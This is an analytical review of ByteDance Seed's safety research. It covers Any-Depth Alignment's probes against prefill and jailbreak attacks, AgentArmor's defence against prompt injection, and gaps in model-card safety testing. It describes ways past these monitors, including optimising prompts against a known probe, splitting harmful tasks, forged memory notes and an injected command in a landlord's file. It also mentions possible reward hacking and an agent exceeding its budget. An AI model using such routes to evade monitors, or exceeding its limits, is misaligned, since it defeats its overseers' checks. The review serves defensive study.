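A chat model receives a conversation as a single text in a fixed format called the chat template, which uses special markers to show where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. The assistant header is the short run of tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. In Llama 3.1, it consists of a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens the header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header and a blank line.

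The first tokens after this header determine whether a model with shallow alignment refuses. Any-Depth Alignment (ADA) uses this by inserting the header again in the middle of an answer. The model then treats the unfinished answer as a completed turn and begins a new one. This returns it to the point where safety training has the most effect, and the conversation now includes the harmful text, which is harder to disguise than the request.

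The first version of ADA, called Rethinking, works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary branch of the conversation, reusing the calculations already stored for it.
2. It adds the assistant header to the branch.
3. The model writes up to 20 tokens there.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and stops the original answer. Otherwise it deletes the branch and the answer continues.

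Rethinking needs no training and no access to the model's internals, so the researchers could try it on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 through its public interface. They imitated the header by adding an assistant turn containing only the word "assistant". With 100 harmful tokens prefilled, Claude refused less than 25% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. With Rethinking, it refused over 95%, even when 500 harmful tokens were prefilled.

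Rethinking works less well on models that are less inclined to refuse in the first place. With Rethinking, jailbreak prompts still had an average success rate of 7.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 60% on Ministral 8B, which has much weaker safety training.

### Reading the hidden state with a linear probe

The second version does not wait for the model to write a refusal. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. The hidden state carries information about the token and everything before it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

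$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ a list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the function that reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a probability. Training changes only $w$ and $b$, not the chat model. In a toy example where $h$ has two numbers, let $w = (1.5,\ 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. A hidden state of $(2,\ -1)$ gives a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 82%, while $(0.2,\ 0.4)$ gives −0.5 and 38%. With a threshold of 50%, the software would stop the first answer and let the second continue.

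At each check, the software inserts the header, runs the model over it once and applies the probe to the hidden state of one header token at one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the token is the word "assistant" and the layer is 15.

To train the probes, Zhang and colleagues collected 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful answers. They kept up to the first 500 tokens of each and inserted a header every 25 tokens, which gave about 600,000 examples. On 60,000 further examples, the probes were more than 99.5% accurate across the model families tested, compared with about 67% for always guessing "harmless".

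The probe separated harmful from harmless text better when it read hidden states at an inserted header than at the latest word of the answer. As the answer went on, the separation improved at the header but worsened at the latest word. Right after the user's prompt, before the answer began, hidden states for the two groups overlapped heavily, which helps explain why disguised prompts succeed. A single word from the header worked nearly as well as the whole header or better, while a plain line break was clearly worse.

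However, all the harmful training answers came from one jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless ones came from two public collections, so a probe could reach high accuracy partly by recognising that model's style. The prefill tests don't rule this out, because their harmful text also came from a jailbroken GPT model. In the jailbreak tests, the model under attack writes the harmful text itself, which makes them more convincing.

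### The cost of checking and the risk of false alarms

If the software checks a 1,000-token answer every 100 tokens, including at the end, it makes 10 checks. Rethinking writes up to 20 tokens at each check, or up to 200 in total, which the user never sees. When Zhang and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts, they checked every 25 tokens, which would mean 40 checks and up to 800 extra tokens for the same answer. The probe writes no tokens, and the researchers found that each check takes it about as long as generating one ordinary token.

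| Version | Interval | Checks | Extra tokens written | Approximate extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking | 100 tokens | 10 | Up to 200 | Up to 20% |
| Rethinking | 25 tokens | 40 | Up to 800 | Up to 80% |
| Probe | 100 tokens | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Probe | 25 tokens | 40 | 0 | 4% |

A separate guard model takes more time and memory than the probe because it has to read the whole answer again. For a 10,000-token answer, one check by a guard model with 8 billion parameters took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 MB of memory. The probe took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 MB, almost regardless of the answer's length. This difference is a strong practical argument for the probe, since it lets a company run checks often.

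But frequent checks also provide more chances to stop a harmless answer. If each check has a false-alarm rate of $f$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

A probe that is 99.5% accurate could have a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per check. At that rate, it would stop 4.9% of harmless answers if it checked each one 10 times, and 18% if it checked each one 40 times. Companies would be unlikely to accept either rate in a product.

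Zhang and colleagues measured much lower rates. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe stopped between 0% and 1.8% of answers on seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it stopped 0.4%. If each answer had 40 independent checks, a rate of 0.4% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per check. The measured rates are lower partly because the checks aren't independent. An answer about cooking, for example, is likely to look harmless at every check. Many benchmark answers are also short, and some of the probe's errors must have been harmful answers it missed rather than false alarms.

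The 0.4% seems to include only the answers that the probe stopped. Gemma 2 refused 14% of the XSTest questions without any added defence, and those refusals would remain because ADA can only make a model stricter.

### Results against prefilled answers and jailbreak prompts

The main experiments covered Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, a Mistral model, a small DeepSeek reasoning model and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. The probe kept refusals close to 100% on all of them, even with up to 2,500 harmful tokens already in the answer. Rethinking did badly on the DeepSeek model, but the probe still worked, so harmful answers can be detected from the hidden state even if the model rarely refuses.

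The table gives percentages for Gemma 2 9B. Self-defence means asking the model whether its own answer so far is harmful. The two guard models are Meta's Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian. The jailbreak column shows the average success rate of four kinds of attack on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Defence | Refused after 500 tokens, AdvBench | Refused after 500 tokens, HEx-PHI | Jailbreaks that succeeded | XSTest questions refused |
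|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.3 | 76.5 | 14.0 |
| Deep alignment | 58.1 | 47.0 | 62.5 | 12.8 |
| Self-defence | 99.2 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 20.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Granite Guardian | 99.6 | 95.6 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| ADA, Rethinking | 90.8 | 79.2 | 19.5 | 6.2 |
| ADA, probe | 100.0 | 99.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The probe did best in three of the four columns. Self-defence and Granite Guardian stopped slightly more jailbreaks, but each attack was tested on only 50 requests, so one request is 2%. The probe stands out because it was about as effective as the best guard model while raising fewer false alarms and using a fraction of the compute. Rethinking clearly improved on deep alignment but was less effective than asking Gemma about its own answer.

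The paper's main claim is that ADA cuts the success rate of jailbreak prompts from over 50% to below 3%. This is right for Gemma 2 on AdvBench, where the average fell from 76.5% to 2.0%. Across the five models in the detailed results, the success rate with the probe averaged 2.5% on AdvBench and 5.2% on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench. The worst case was Qwen 2.5 on JailbreakBench, where one attack succeeded 18% of the time. These are still very large reductions, since the average success rate without a defence ranged from 44% to 98% across the five models.

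The researchers counted an attack as failed if any check led to a refusal, so stopping an answer after 900 tokens counted the same as stopping it after 25. A user watching the text appear could have read most of the answer by the 900th token. It would help to report the average length of harmful text that got through before the stop, alongside the success rate.

### After fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune models, and even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. After 50 updates, the deeply aligned version's refusal rate with 100 prefilled tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The probe, which the researchers had trained on the original model, still led to refusals more than 99% of the time after 1,000 updates. After training on harmful answers instead, the refusal rate with the probe was about 90%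 for Gemma 2 and close to 100% for Llama 2.

The jailbreak results after fine-tuning were worse, and the paper's main text doesn't mention this. Before fine-tuning, the AutoDAN attack succeeded against the probe-protected Gemma 2 in 2% of cases. After 100 updates on the harmless data it succeeded in 34%, and after 500 in 50%. The success rate against Llama 2 stayed at 4% or less throughout. Oddly, fine-tuning on harmful data weakened Gemma 2's protection less, and AutoDAN succeeded in at most 20% of cases.

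Turning off the fine-tuned changes while the probe ran lowered the 50% to 38%, so a mismatch between the probe and the altered model may be part of the problem. Retraining the probe after each round of fine-tuning would take little compute and might help, but the paper doesn't report testing this. A probe may stop working on an updated model even if it still passes the prefill test.

### Independent tests in 2026

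*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, November 2026) compared both versions of ADA with its own defence on newer models and confirmed ADA's central result. With 500 harmful tokens prefilled, attacks on the three undefended models in its main tests succeeded 83% to 94% of the time. ADA's probe reduced this to at most 0.3% on Llama 3.1, 5.0% on Qwen3.5 and 8.9% on Gemma 4. Rethinking was less consistent, stopping every such attack on Qwen3.5 but letting through nearly a third of those from one dataset on the older Qwen3.

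The results for false alarms were different. The table shows the percentage of XSTest questions that each model refused with and without the probe, according to two automated judges, and its score on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

| Model | Refused, first judge: without → with probe | Refused, second judge: without → with probe | GSM8K: without → with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
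| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6 → 8.4 | 6.8 → 6.8 | 84 → 84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0 → 21.2 | 2.8 → 3.2 | 94 → 91 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 6.0 → 40.8 | 4.4 → 4.8 | 94 → 86 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0 → 60.4 | 9.2 → 12.8 | 94 → 85 |

The first judge, WildGuard, classified most of Gemma 4's responses to harmless questions as refusals when the probe was on. The second judge, a DeepSeek model, found only a small increase in refusals. The results may differ because ADA cuts off answers partway through. The DeepSeek model was instructed to count a genuine attempt to help as an answer, so it may have counted partial answers, which a user would probably consider refusals.

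The mathematics scores suggest that the probe does cut off harmless answers. With it running, Gemma 4 solved nine fewer problems out of 100 and Qwen3.5 eight fewer. The probe can change an answer only by stopping it, and nothing in a school mathematics problem should set it off. The drops are consistent with the formula for accumulated false alarms. The length limit allowed up to 40 checks per answer, and a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per check would stop about 8% of answers over 40 checks.

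It isn't clear how much of this is due to ADA itself. Zhang and colleagues had released probes for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 but not for the two newer models, so Yang and colleagues trained those with the official code. The two models with probes trained by Yang's group had the worst results, while Llama 3.1, which used an official probe, had almost no false alarms. Yang's group was also promoting a rival method, and it used a broader list of refusal phrases to judge Rethinking on harmless questions than on harmful ones, which probably exaggerated that version's false alarms. Still, a method that needs a specialist to tune the probe for every new model is less convenient than the original results suggest. A company would have to measure false alarms on its own model before using it.

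Yang and colleagues also found that, during a prefill attack, a model's internal signals associated with refusing and with recognising harm both weakened as the prefilled text grew longer. The refusal signal fell to the level found in harmless conversations, but the harm signal stayed above that level. This fits Zhang's finding that a probe can detect harm in answers the model doesn't refuse. J-Anchor uses the signals from before the prefilled text as a target and pushes the refusal signal back towards it. In the researchers' tests, J-Anchor was about as effective against prefills as ADA's probe. On the newer models, it caused far fewer false alarms according to WildGuard, but slightly more according to the second judge.

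### Other ways of monitoring an answer

Zhao, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026). At randomly chosen points in an answer, their software adds the words "Note that this is" and measures how likely a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the phrase is likely enough, the software stops the answer.

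The timing of the checks made a large difference. Against one attack on Qwen 2.5, a single check at the end of the answer kept 28.8% of replies safe, while checking at 5% of the tokens along the way kept 93.1% safe. On a Mistral model, the end check already kept 86.9% safe, and the earlier checks raised this to 98.8%. These results support ADA's basic idea without relying on its header or probe.

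Checking every 25 tokens still leaves a gap in which harmful text can reach the user. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for checking each token before releasing it. They also criticise monitors that always read the same layer, since the most useful layer can vary within an answer. Their other criticism is of training data that labels every part of a harmful answer as harmful, since the opening sentence is often innocuous. ADA reads a fixed layer and appears to label its training examples this way, so both criticisms apply to it, though Wei's group did not include ADA in its comparison. Their monitor has about 16 million trainable parameters, compared with a few thousand for a linear probe.

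An operator using ADA could close the gap more simply by holding back each stretch of text until it passes the next check. At 25 milliseconds per token, a 25-token interval would delay the text by about 0.6 seconds, which many users would accept.

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ADA among defences that may change how the model writes or slow it down. The concern about speed applies more to Rethinking than to ADA's probe. By the rough count above, the probe would keep about 96% of normal speed with a check every 25 tokens. TERM's own method, which adjusts the model's internal updates when its attention becomes unusually spread out, keeps 94.3%.

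Another option is to monitor the prompt instead of the answer. Kwon points out that a prefill can't change the hidden states of the prompt before it, so a probe reading those states is immune to prefill attacks. But jailbreaks that disguise the request do change them. Kwon's probe also had trouble with unfamiliar wording, with an average score of 0.97 on harmful requests phrased like its training data and 0.49 on those phrased differently. Training it on more varied requests made it more sensitive, but raised its false alarm rate on harmless questions that sound alarming from 12% to 64%. There is good reason to check both prompts and answers, since answers give a monitor more evidence.

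### Where the method can be used

ADA works only if the operator controls the software that runs the model. Someone who downloads a model's parameters can leave the checks out, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The probe also needs the hidden states, which hosted services normally don't expose to customers. ByteDance could run the probe on its own servers for Doubao, and it would suit the new department's task of monitoring risk. A company that rents a model from another provider could use only Rethinking.

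This limits the importance of the prefill results. A user can prefill an answer only if the provider offers that feature, which it could withdraw, or if the user runs the model, in which case they can remove ADA. For a consumer app, the results for jailbreak prompts matter much more, and those are good but not as strong.

They may also overstate how well the probe would work against determined attackers. The paper uses standard attacks meant to make the chat model comply, and describes none designed to fool the probe as well. An attacker who knew the probe's weights could search for prompts that lead to a harmful answer while keeping the weighted sum low, and a linear probe is a simple target for such a search. Keeping the weights secret, changing the probe from time to time, or combining it with a guard model that works differently would make this harder. An attacker could also ask for an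 answer in an unusual form, or divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. A probe trained on openly harmful answers in ordinary prose may not recognise either.

### Stopping an agent before it acts

Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting the header just before an agent acts, so that the software can block the action if the probe raises an alarm. That is the right moment, because some actions can't be undone. Checking once per action would also require far fewer checks than checking every 25 tokens, with fewer chances of a false alarm.

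The existing probes probably wouldn't be enough to detect harmful actions by agents, because they learned to recognise harmful text. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or a company's only copy of its accounts. Whether the command is harmful depends on what the user asked for and what the agent has permission to do. The hidden state might contain that information if it appears earlier in the conversation, but a probe would need training examples of authorised and unauthorised actions to learn to detect it. The 2025 paper leaves this to future work. Its 30,000 training answers contain conversations and harmful instructions but no record of an agent exceeding its permissions.

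## The Responsible AI team's work on agents, memory and model internals

Any-Depth Alignment left the actions of agents to future work, but Seed's Responsible AI team was already building agents. In May 2026, the team's page showed only the PaSa paper. By late June, it also showed the papers on stored knowledge and on what agents should remember.

The selection may reflect the work of one group of colleagues, since Yuan Lin and Hang Li co-wrote all three papers. Li also co-wrote the Answer-Then-Check paper, which fits the team's stated aim of "safe and sustainable AI" better but was not included. The team may have thought it less representative, or the paper may have come from another part of Seed.

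### PaSa

Search engines handle broad topics well but often miss papers that answer a narrow question, such as which studies applied one family of algorithms to reinforcement learning in changing environments. A human researcher would find one good paper and follow its citations. To automate this, He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PaSa*, trained two models with 7 billion parameters each. The first, the Crawler, collects papers in a queue and has three possible actions:

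1. Search: it writes a query, sends it to Google and adds the results to the queue.
2. Expand: it picks a section of the paper it is reading and adds every paper cited there.
3. Stop: it moves on to the next paper in the queue.

The second model, the Selector, reads the title and abstract of each paper in the queue and decides whether it meets the request.

For training data, the researchers had GPT-4o write about 35,000 questions based on the related-work sections of AI conference papers, with the cited papers as answers. The Crawler first imitated example searches and then went through reinforcement learning with PPO. Each action earned the reward

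$$r = \alpha n - c$$

where $n$ is the number of new matching papers, $c$ the cost of the action and $\alpha$ the value of each match. If $\alpha$ is 1.5 and a search costs 0.1, a search that finds two new matches earns 2.9, and one that finds nothing loses 0.1. A related-work section cites only some of the relevant papers, so a paper also counted as a match if the Selector accepted it.

The main test used 50 questions from AI researchers who had tried the system. Annotators, including computer science professors, judged an average of 76 candidate papers per question.

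| System | Relevant papers it found | Share of its results that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with search | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| PaSa's design, run with GPT-4o | 30.8% | 47.2% |
| PaSa before reinforcement learning | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| PaSa, rewarded only for listed answers | 51.5% | 54.9% |
| PaSa | 61.1% | 51.5% |

Reinforcement learning added 20 percentage points to the share of relevant papers PaSa found. Its lead over the GPT-4o version may be slightly overstated, because the annotators judged everything PaSa found but apparently not papers that only the GPT-4o version found. *SPAR* (2025) reports better results than PaSa's from an agent that needs no training. *ScholarQuest* (2026) argues that PaSa's set of 50 questions covers too few topics and that its generated questions may reflect the citation habits in the papers they were based on.

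PaSa was not meant as safety research. The limitations its developers list are its focus on machine learning and the small size of its models. But one of their experiments shows how strongly a single reward setting can affect an agent's behaviour. They trained the Crawler with four values of $\alpha$ and tested it on the generated questions:

| Value of each match ($\alpha$) | Searches and expansions | Relevant papers in the final results |
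|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 176 | 46.0% |
| 1.0 | 320 | 47.9% |
| 1.5 | 382 | 48.3% |
| 2.0 | 786 | 48.7% |

As He and colleagues conclude, developers can influence the agent's behaviour by adjusting the reward. In the last step, the agent doubled its activity but improved by less than half a percentage point. Extra searches do little harm, but the same tendency would be a problem in an agent that sends messages or spends money. That is an inference from the table, and it suggests that developers of such agents should count actions as well as successes.

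Using the Selector's decisions in the reward could also allow reward hacking. On 200 hand-labelled examples, 95% of the papers it accepted were relevant, which leaves some errors for the Crawler to exploit. Including its decisions in the reward helped the Crawler find more relevant papers but lowered the share of results that were relevant from 54.9% to 51.5%. The Crawler may have learned to collect papers that the Selector wrongly accepts, but the drop could also have come from a wider search bringing in more borderline papers.

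Someone could hide an instruction in a paper that PaSa reads, a risk shared by any agent that reads the web. The damage would be small, because the Crawler can only search, follow citations and stop. Restricting what an agent can do is one of the simplest safeguards, but it doesn't suit a general assistant, which people buy because it can do many things.

### The function token hypothesis

In *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) argue that words such as "the" and "of" play a large part in retrieving what a model knows, even though they carry little meaning. They define function tokens as the 122 most frequent tokens in a large sample of web text, which make up 40% of the sample. Most are articles, prepositions, conjunctions or punctuation marks. All other tokens are content tokens.

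The hypothesis is that when a model is writing, function tokens activate whatever information from the earlier text best predicts the next token, and that during pretraining, predicting the content token that follows a function token drives the model's learning.

To test the first part, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are models that break a hidden state $y$ into a weighted sum of features:

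$$y = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + \dots + c_n f_n$$

Most of the weights $c_i$ are zero for any given token, and many of the features $f_i$ correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Russia. Google has published autoencoders with about a million features per layer for its model Gemma 2 9B. The researchers ran the model on 10,000 documents and recorded which features each token activated at least once. In a middle layer, the full stop alone activated 51% of the features, and the ten most frequent tokens together activated 76%. The same ten tokens activated 49% in an early layer and 68% in a late one.

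These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The documents contained about 5 million tokens, so a full stop had far more chances than a rare word such as "Tokyo" to activate any given feature at least once. Comparing equal numbers of occurrences of each token would be fairer.

In the second, more direct experiment, the researchers changed the hidden state of the chat version of Gemma only at the last token of the prompt, a line break. The model normally answers "Japan" when asked "Where is Mount Fuji?" Activating a feature for speaking Chinese made it answer in Chinese, and activating the Russia feature made it answer "Russia". When the prompt asked for a university, the Russia feature produced Moscow State University, so it was affecting the meaning of the answer and not just inserting a word. These few cases show that a change at this position can control the answer, but not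 that function tokens can do so in general or that a content token in the same place couldn't.

Zhang and colleagues tested the second part of the hypothesis by training two models from scratch on 627 billion tokens and measuring the loss on each kind of prediction. The table shows these losses, and lower is better.

| Token to predict | 1.5 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
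| Function token after a content token | 1.90 | 1.64 |
| Function token after a function token | 2.12 | 1.87 |
| Content token after a content token | 3.69 | 3.08 |
| Content token after a function token | 4.88 | 4.27 |

The last row makes sense, because many nouns could follow "the". The number of features also grew during training in the smaller model, the only one the researchers examined for this. They conclude that the hardest kind of prediction caused the growth, and that the experiments "convincingly validated" the hypothesis. That conclusion is too strong, because the predictions and the growth occurred in the same training run. Establishing a cause would take another run in which those predictions counted for less. The larger model also improved by 0.61 on content tokens regardless of which kind of token came before them, so greater size did not especially help with predictions after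 function tokens.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tested a related idea, that function tokens relay information through a text. Prepositions had a special role in OPT-1.3B, but function tokens had none in GPT-2, and in Llama the pattern reversed over long distances. Increasing attention to function tokens had little effect on the models' ability to retrieve information and sometimes reduced it.

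Of the three papers on the team's page, this one best matches the promise to study AI's "core mechanisms". It suggests that its findings could inform training methods for "enhancing alignment with human values", but it does not test this, and its experiments did not involve refusals or harmful text.

Any-Depth Alignment suggests that function tokens might be useful for monitoring. The line break that the researchers edited in Gemma is part of the assistant header, which begins the model's turn and is where that method's probe detects harmful answers. But the probe worked clearly worse at a plain line break elsewhere in the text, so being a function token is not enough to make a position useful for monitoring.

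A natural next experiment would compare the features active at these positions before and after safety training. The authors list the effect of post-training on such patterns as an open question. The results could also help attackers, because anyone with a model's parameters could suppress the features that lead to a refusal.

### TaskMem

An agent that watches through a camera can't store everything it sees. In *Task-Focused Memorization for Multimodal Agents*, Zou, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide what to write down. The first phase of their method, TaskMem, rewards the model for accurate notes. The second begins once the agent is in use and trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, with a reward based on the agent's recent tasks. For example, an agent that often has to find lost keys would learn to note where people put them.

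The researchers adapted three sets of questions about videos so that the agent sees the footage as it arrives and must later answer from its notes alone. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that handles images and text, TaskMem raised accuracy from 61.6% to 67.9% on VideoMME, from 38.4% to 45.4% on EgoLife and from 22.3% to 27.6% on EgoTempo. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored lower than the trained agent on VideoMME and EgoLife but higher on EgoTempo, at 32.1%. EgoLife and EgoTempo use first-person video, the closest to what a wearable assistant would record, and the trained agent still failed on most of their questions.

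The team page leaves out a closely related paper, *Seeing, Listening, Remembering, and Reasoning* (Long, He and colleagues, 2026). Three of the paper's eight authors also worked on TaskMem. It describes M3-Agent, an earlier agent with long-term memory. M3-Agent beat an agent built from Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o by 5 to 8 percentage points on three tests.

Zou and colleagues' summary of TaskMem covers accuracy and relevance to tasks but not privacy or attacks, so the connection to safety is an inference, though not a distant one. First-person video captures letters, medicines and people who never agreed to be recorded. An agent that keeps only what its tasks require would store less of this, which helps privacy. But the most useful details are often private, such as when someone takes their medication, and a reward for usefulness alone would favour keeping them. Developers could add a penalty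 for storing certain kinds of information.

Memory also lets a single successful attack have lasting effects. *Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, defines 14 classes of attack on the parts of an agent, including its memory. If an agent reads and remembers a forged note saying that its owner has approved all payments to some account, the note could affect decisions weeks later. Rewarding accurate notes would not prevent such an attack, because an accurate record of a forged note is still misleading unless it includes where the note came from. TaskMem's second phase might add another weakness, since an attacker who could submit enough tasks might change what the agent records.

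### AgentArmor, a defence from another ByteDance team

ByteDance developed a defence for agents called AgentArmor in 2025, but Seed does not appear to have built it. BestHub's *How Hidden Prompt Attacks Threaten OpenClaw Agents and the AgentArmor Defense*, a republished developer article, credits ByteDance's Jeddak team. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, has promoted AgentArmor to developers, including in Volcano Engine Developer Services' *Why AI Agents Risk Losing Control and How AgentArmor Secures Them*.

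AgentArmor treats the record of what an agent has done as a computer program and checks it for forbidden flows of information:

1. The software records the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
2. A language model works out which earlier text led to each action. If the user asks for a reminder to be sent to everyone at a meeting, the decision to send an email comes from the user, and the addresses come from a tool that looked them up.
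3. A registry adds effects that the record doesn't show. For example, copying a code repository also creates a folder on the computer.
4. Each item gets a low, medium or high label for confidentiality and another for integrity, meaning how far the agent can trust it. An item with several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them.
5. The software checks every connection. Confidential information must not reach a less confidential destination, and untrusted information must not influence something that requires trust. If a check fails, the software stops the agent.

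A web page might contain a hidden instruction to transfer money. A payment that results from it inherits the page's low integrity, so a rule that payments need high integrity would block it. Applied too simply, the same rule would also stop a user from paying a genuine invoice, because the account number comes from the invoice. AgentArmor records the source of the decision separately from the source of each detail, so a developer can write different rules for the two.

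The developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and hundreds of prompt injection attacks in settings such as email, banking and travel. The table compares it with three other kinds of defence.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 76% |
| Tool permissions written for each task | 2% | 64% |
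| Generated code with strict control of information | 0% | 48% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |

AgentArmor stopped nearly as many attacks as the strictest defence while completing far more tasks. Fine-tuning did slightly better on both measures, but it requires access to the model's parameters. AgentArmor leaves the model unchanged, so a company could use it with a rented model.

The last column describes an agent that is not under attack. When AgentArmor detects an attack, it stops the whole run, so the user's task fails too. With GPT-4o, agents completed 48% of their tasks during attacks. The false alarm rate in these tests averaged 2% with GPT-4o and 8% with the smaller GPT-4o mini, reaching 19% with the smaller model on one type of attack. AgentArmor took about 21 seconds on average, mostly to build the graph of connections. That would be acceptable for a task that takes several minutes but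 annoying for a quick one.

In AgentArmor's most instructive failure, a user told the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions exactly. An attacker had added a command to the file, and AgentArmor allowed it because the user had told the agent to obey the file. Attacks in which the injected command was simply part of the text rarely worked even without AgentArmor, but it caught only 40% of those that would have succeeded. A stricter setting blocks all commands from files, but it also blocks legitimate tasks. Asking the user to confirm any payment might work better than either setting.

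The defence also depends on a language model to identify what caused each action, and that model reads the attacker's text. The developers acknowledge that attackers could exploit the model's mistakes.

Agents can exceed their permissions without any attacker. Volcano Engine Developer Services' *How Jeddak AgentArmor Secures AI Agents* describes a shopping agent that had a budget of 5,000 yuan but chose a more expensive product. AgentArmor blocked the purchase before checkout. This version of the system uses probabilities instead of fixed labels. It assigns less trust to items that are further from the user's original instruction, and it estimates how well an action fits the user's limits. The article presents the budget case as a demonstration and gives no error rates for this kind of check.

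### Seed's research on agent safety

No Seed paper on injected instructions, tool permissions or unauthorised actions is evident from before October 2026, and neither the May nor the June version of the Responsible AI page lists one. Xiaojun Xu's papers on Answer-Then-Check and Any-Depth Alignment aim to make written replies safer. Any-Depth Alignment, which Andrew Estornell co-wrote, only proposes extending its checks to actions. The agent papers by Hang Li and Yuan Lin are about making agents more capable. Seed may have published safety work on agents elsewhere or kept it internal, so the lack of visible papers is weak evidence about what its engineers know, though it is a better indication of what outsiders can examine.

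The gap became more important in June 2026, when Seed released Seed2.1 and promoted it for carrying out tasks across tools. PaSa's limit of three actions can't protect a model that edits files and runs code. ByteDance could place AgentArmor around Seed2.1 without retraining it, but Volcano Engine Developer Services does not mention Seed2.1 in its article. It is also unclear whether Doubao or the coding tool TRAE uses the defence. AgentArmor would need a registry entry for every tool that a customer connects. Its developers have software that generates these entries, but if an entry omitted one of a tool's effects, AgentArmor would not check that effect.

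## Safety testing of Seed's released models, including CBRN risk

Seed's recent model cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and limits, contain hundreds of benchmark scores. Nearly all of these scores measure how well the models perform tasks rather than how they behave when someone tries to misuse them. Developers usually publish misuse results in model cards, and a company that lets Seed2.1 edit its files would want to see them.

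### The 2023 evaluation guideline

ByteDance's researchers had proposed a broader set of tests in 2023. In *Trustworthy LLMs*, a group at ByteDance Research led by Yang Liu, who also co-wrote that year's unlearning paper, set out a guideline for evaluating alignment. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a later review, lists its seven categories:

1. Reliability: whether the model gives accurate and consistent information.
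2. Safety: whether it avoids harmful or illegal content and protects privacy.
3. Fairness: whether it treats people equally and works equally well for all of them.
4. Resistance to misuse: whether it refuses to help people who want to do harm.
5. Reasoning ability.
6. Social norms: whether it avoids toxic language and respects cultural differences.
7. Robustness: whether its behaviour holds up when inputs change or someone attacks it.

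Separating these categories makes sense because a single safety score would hide the differences between them. For example, a polite model can still help with fraud, and one that refuses to help with fraud can still invent medical facts. The list suits chatbots better than agents because it mostly concerns what a model writes. Weapons knowledge would have to go under misuse, alongside much less serious problems.

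The review also repeated earlier tests on GPT-4 and other well-known models, and found that the models now met more of the criteria. Such results go out of date quickly, so a developer needs new ones for each release.

### What Seed's model cards measure

The table shows how far three of Seed's documents cover the main kinds of safety test.

| Document | Harmful answers and jailbreaks | Agents | Cyberattack ability | CBRN knowledge |
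|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-Thinking, full report | A claim of lower harmfulness, without figures | Programming tasks only | No test | No test |
| Seed1.8 card, evaluation section | No test | Success at ordinary tasks | No test | No test |
| Seed2.0 card, main text | No test | Success at ordinary tasks | One code-breaking exercise | No test |

Seed fine-tuned the first of these models on 400,000 examples. Software could not check the answers to 100,000 of them, and *Seed1.5-Thinking* lists safety among the subjects in that group. It also says that fine-tuning made the model less harmful, but not by how much. The paper's longest passage about safety is fiction written by the model, which was prompted to write a conversation between an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model and had them discuss content filters and red-team data.

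ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) is much longer, and the 2023 categories are useful for judging it. It includes dozens of tests of reasoning and several of reliability, but the reliability results are unflattering. On FactScore, which checks the individual factual claims in a model's longer answers, Seed2.0 Pro scored 71.2, while four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 90.6 and 92.6. Seed2.0 Pro therefore made roughly three to four times as many unsupported claims. The smallest version, Seed2.0 Mini, scored 50.4. The card calls this performance "competitive", which is hard to accept.

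The main text includes no tests of fairness, harmful content, misuse or social norms. One benchmark, VLMsAreBiased, concerns errors in interpreting pictures, not the treatment of different groups of people.

Some of Seed's tests measure behavior relevant to safety without testing safety itself. For example, Seed tested how well the model follows complicated instructions in Chinese, using 912 cases. The biggest improvement over Seed1.8 was in tone, where the score rose from 61.3 to 76.5. One sample prompt asks the model to play someone who answers personal questions with cutting remarks. Users may well want this, but the model scores higher for complying in all nine kinds of instruction in the results. A safety test would add instructions the model should refuse, and check whether following instructions better had made it easier to persuade the model to do something harmful.

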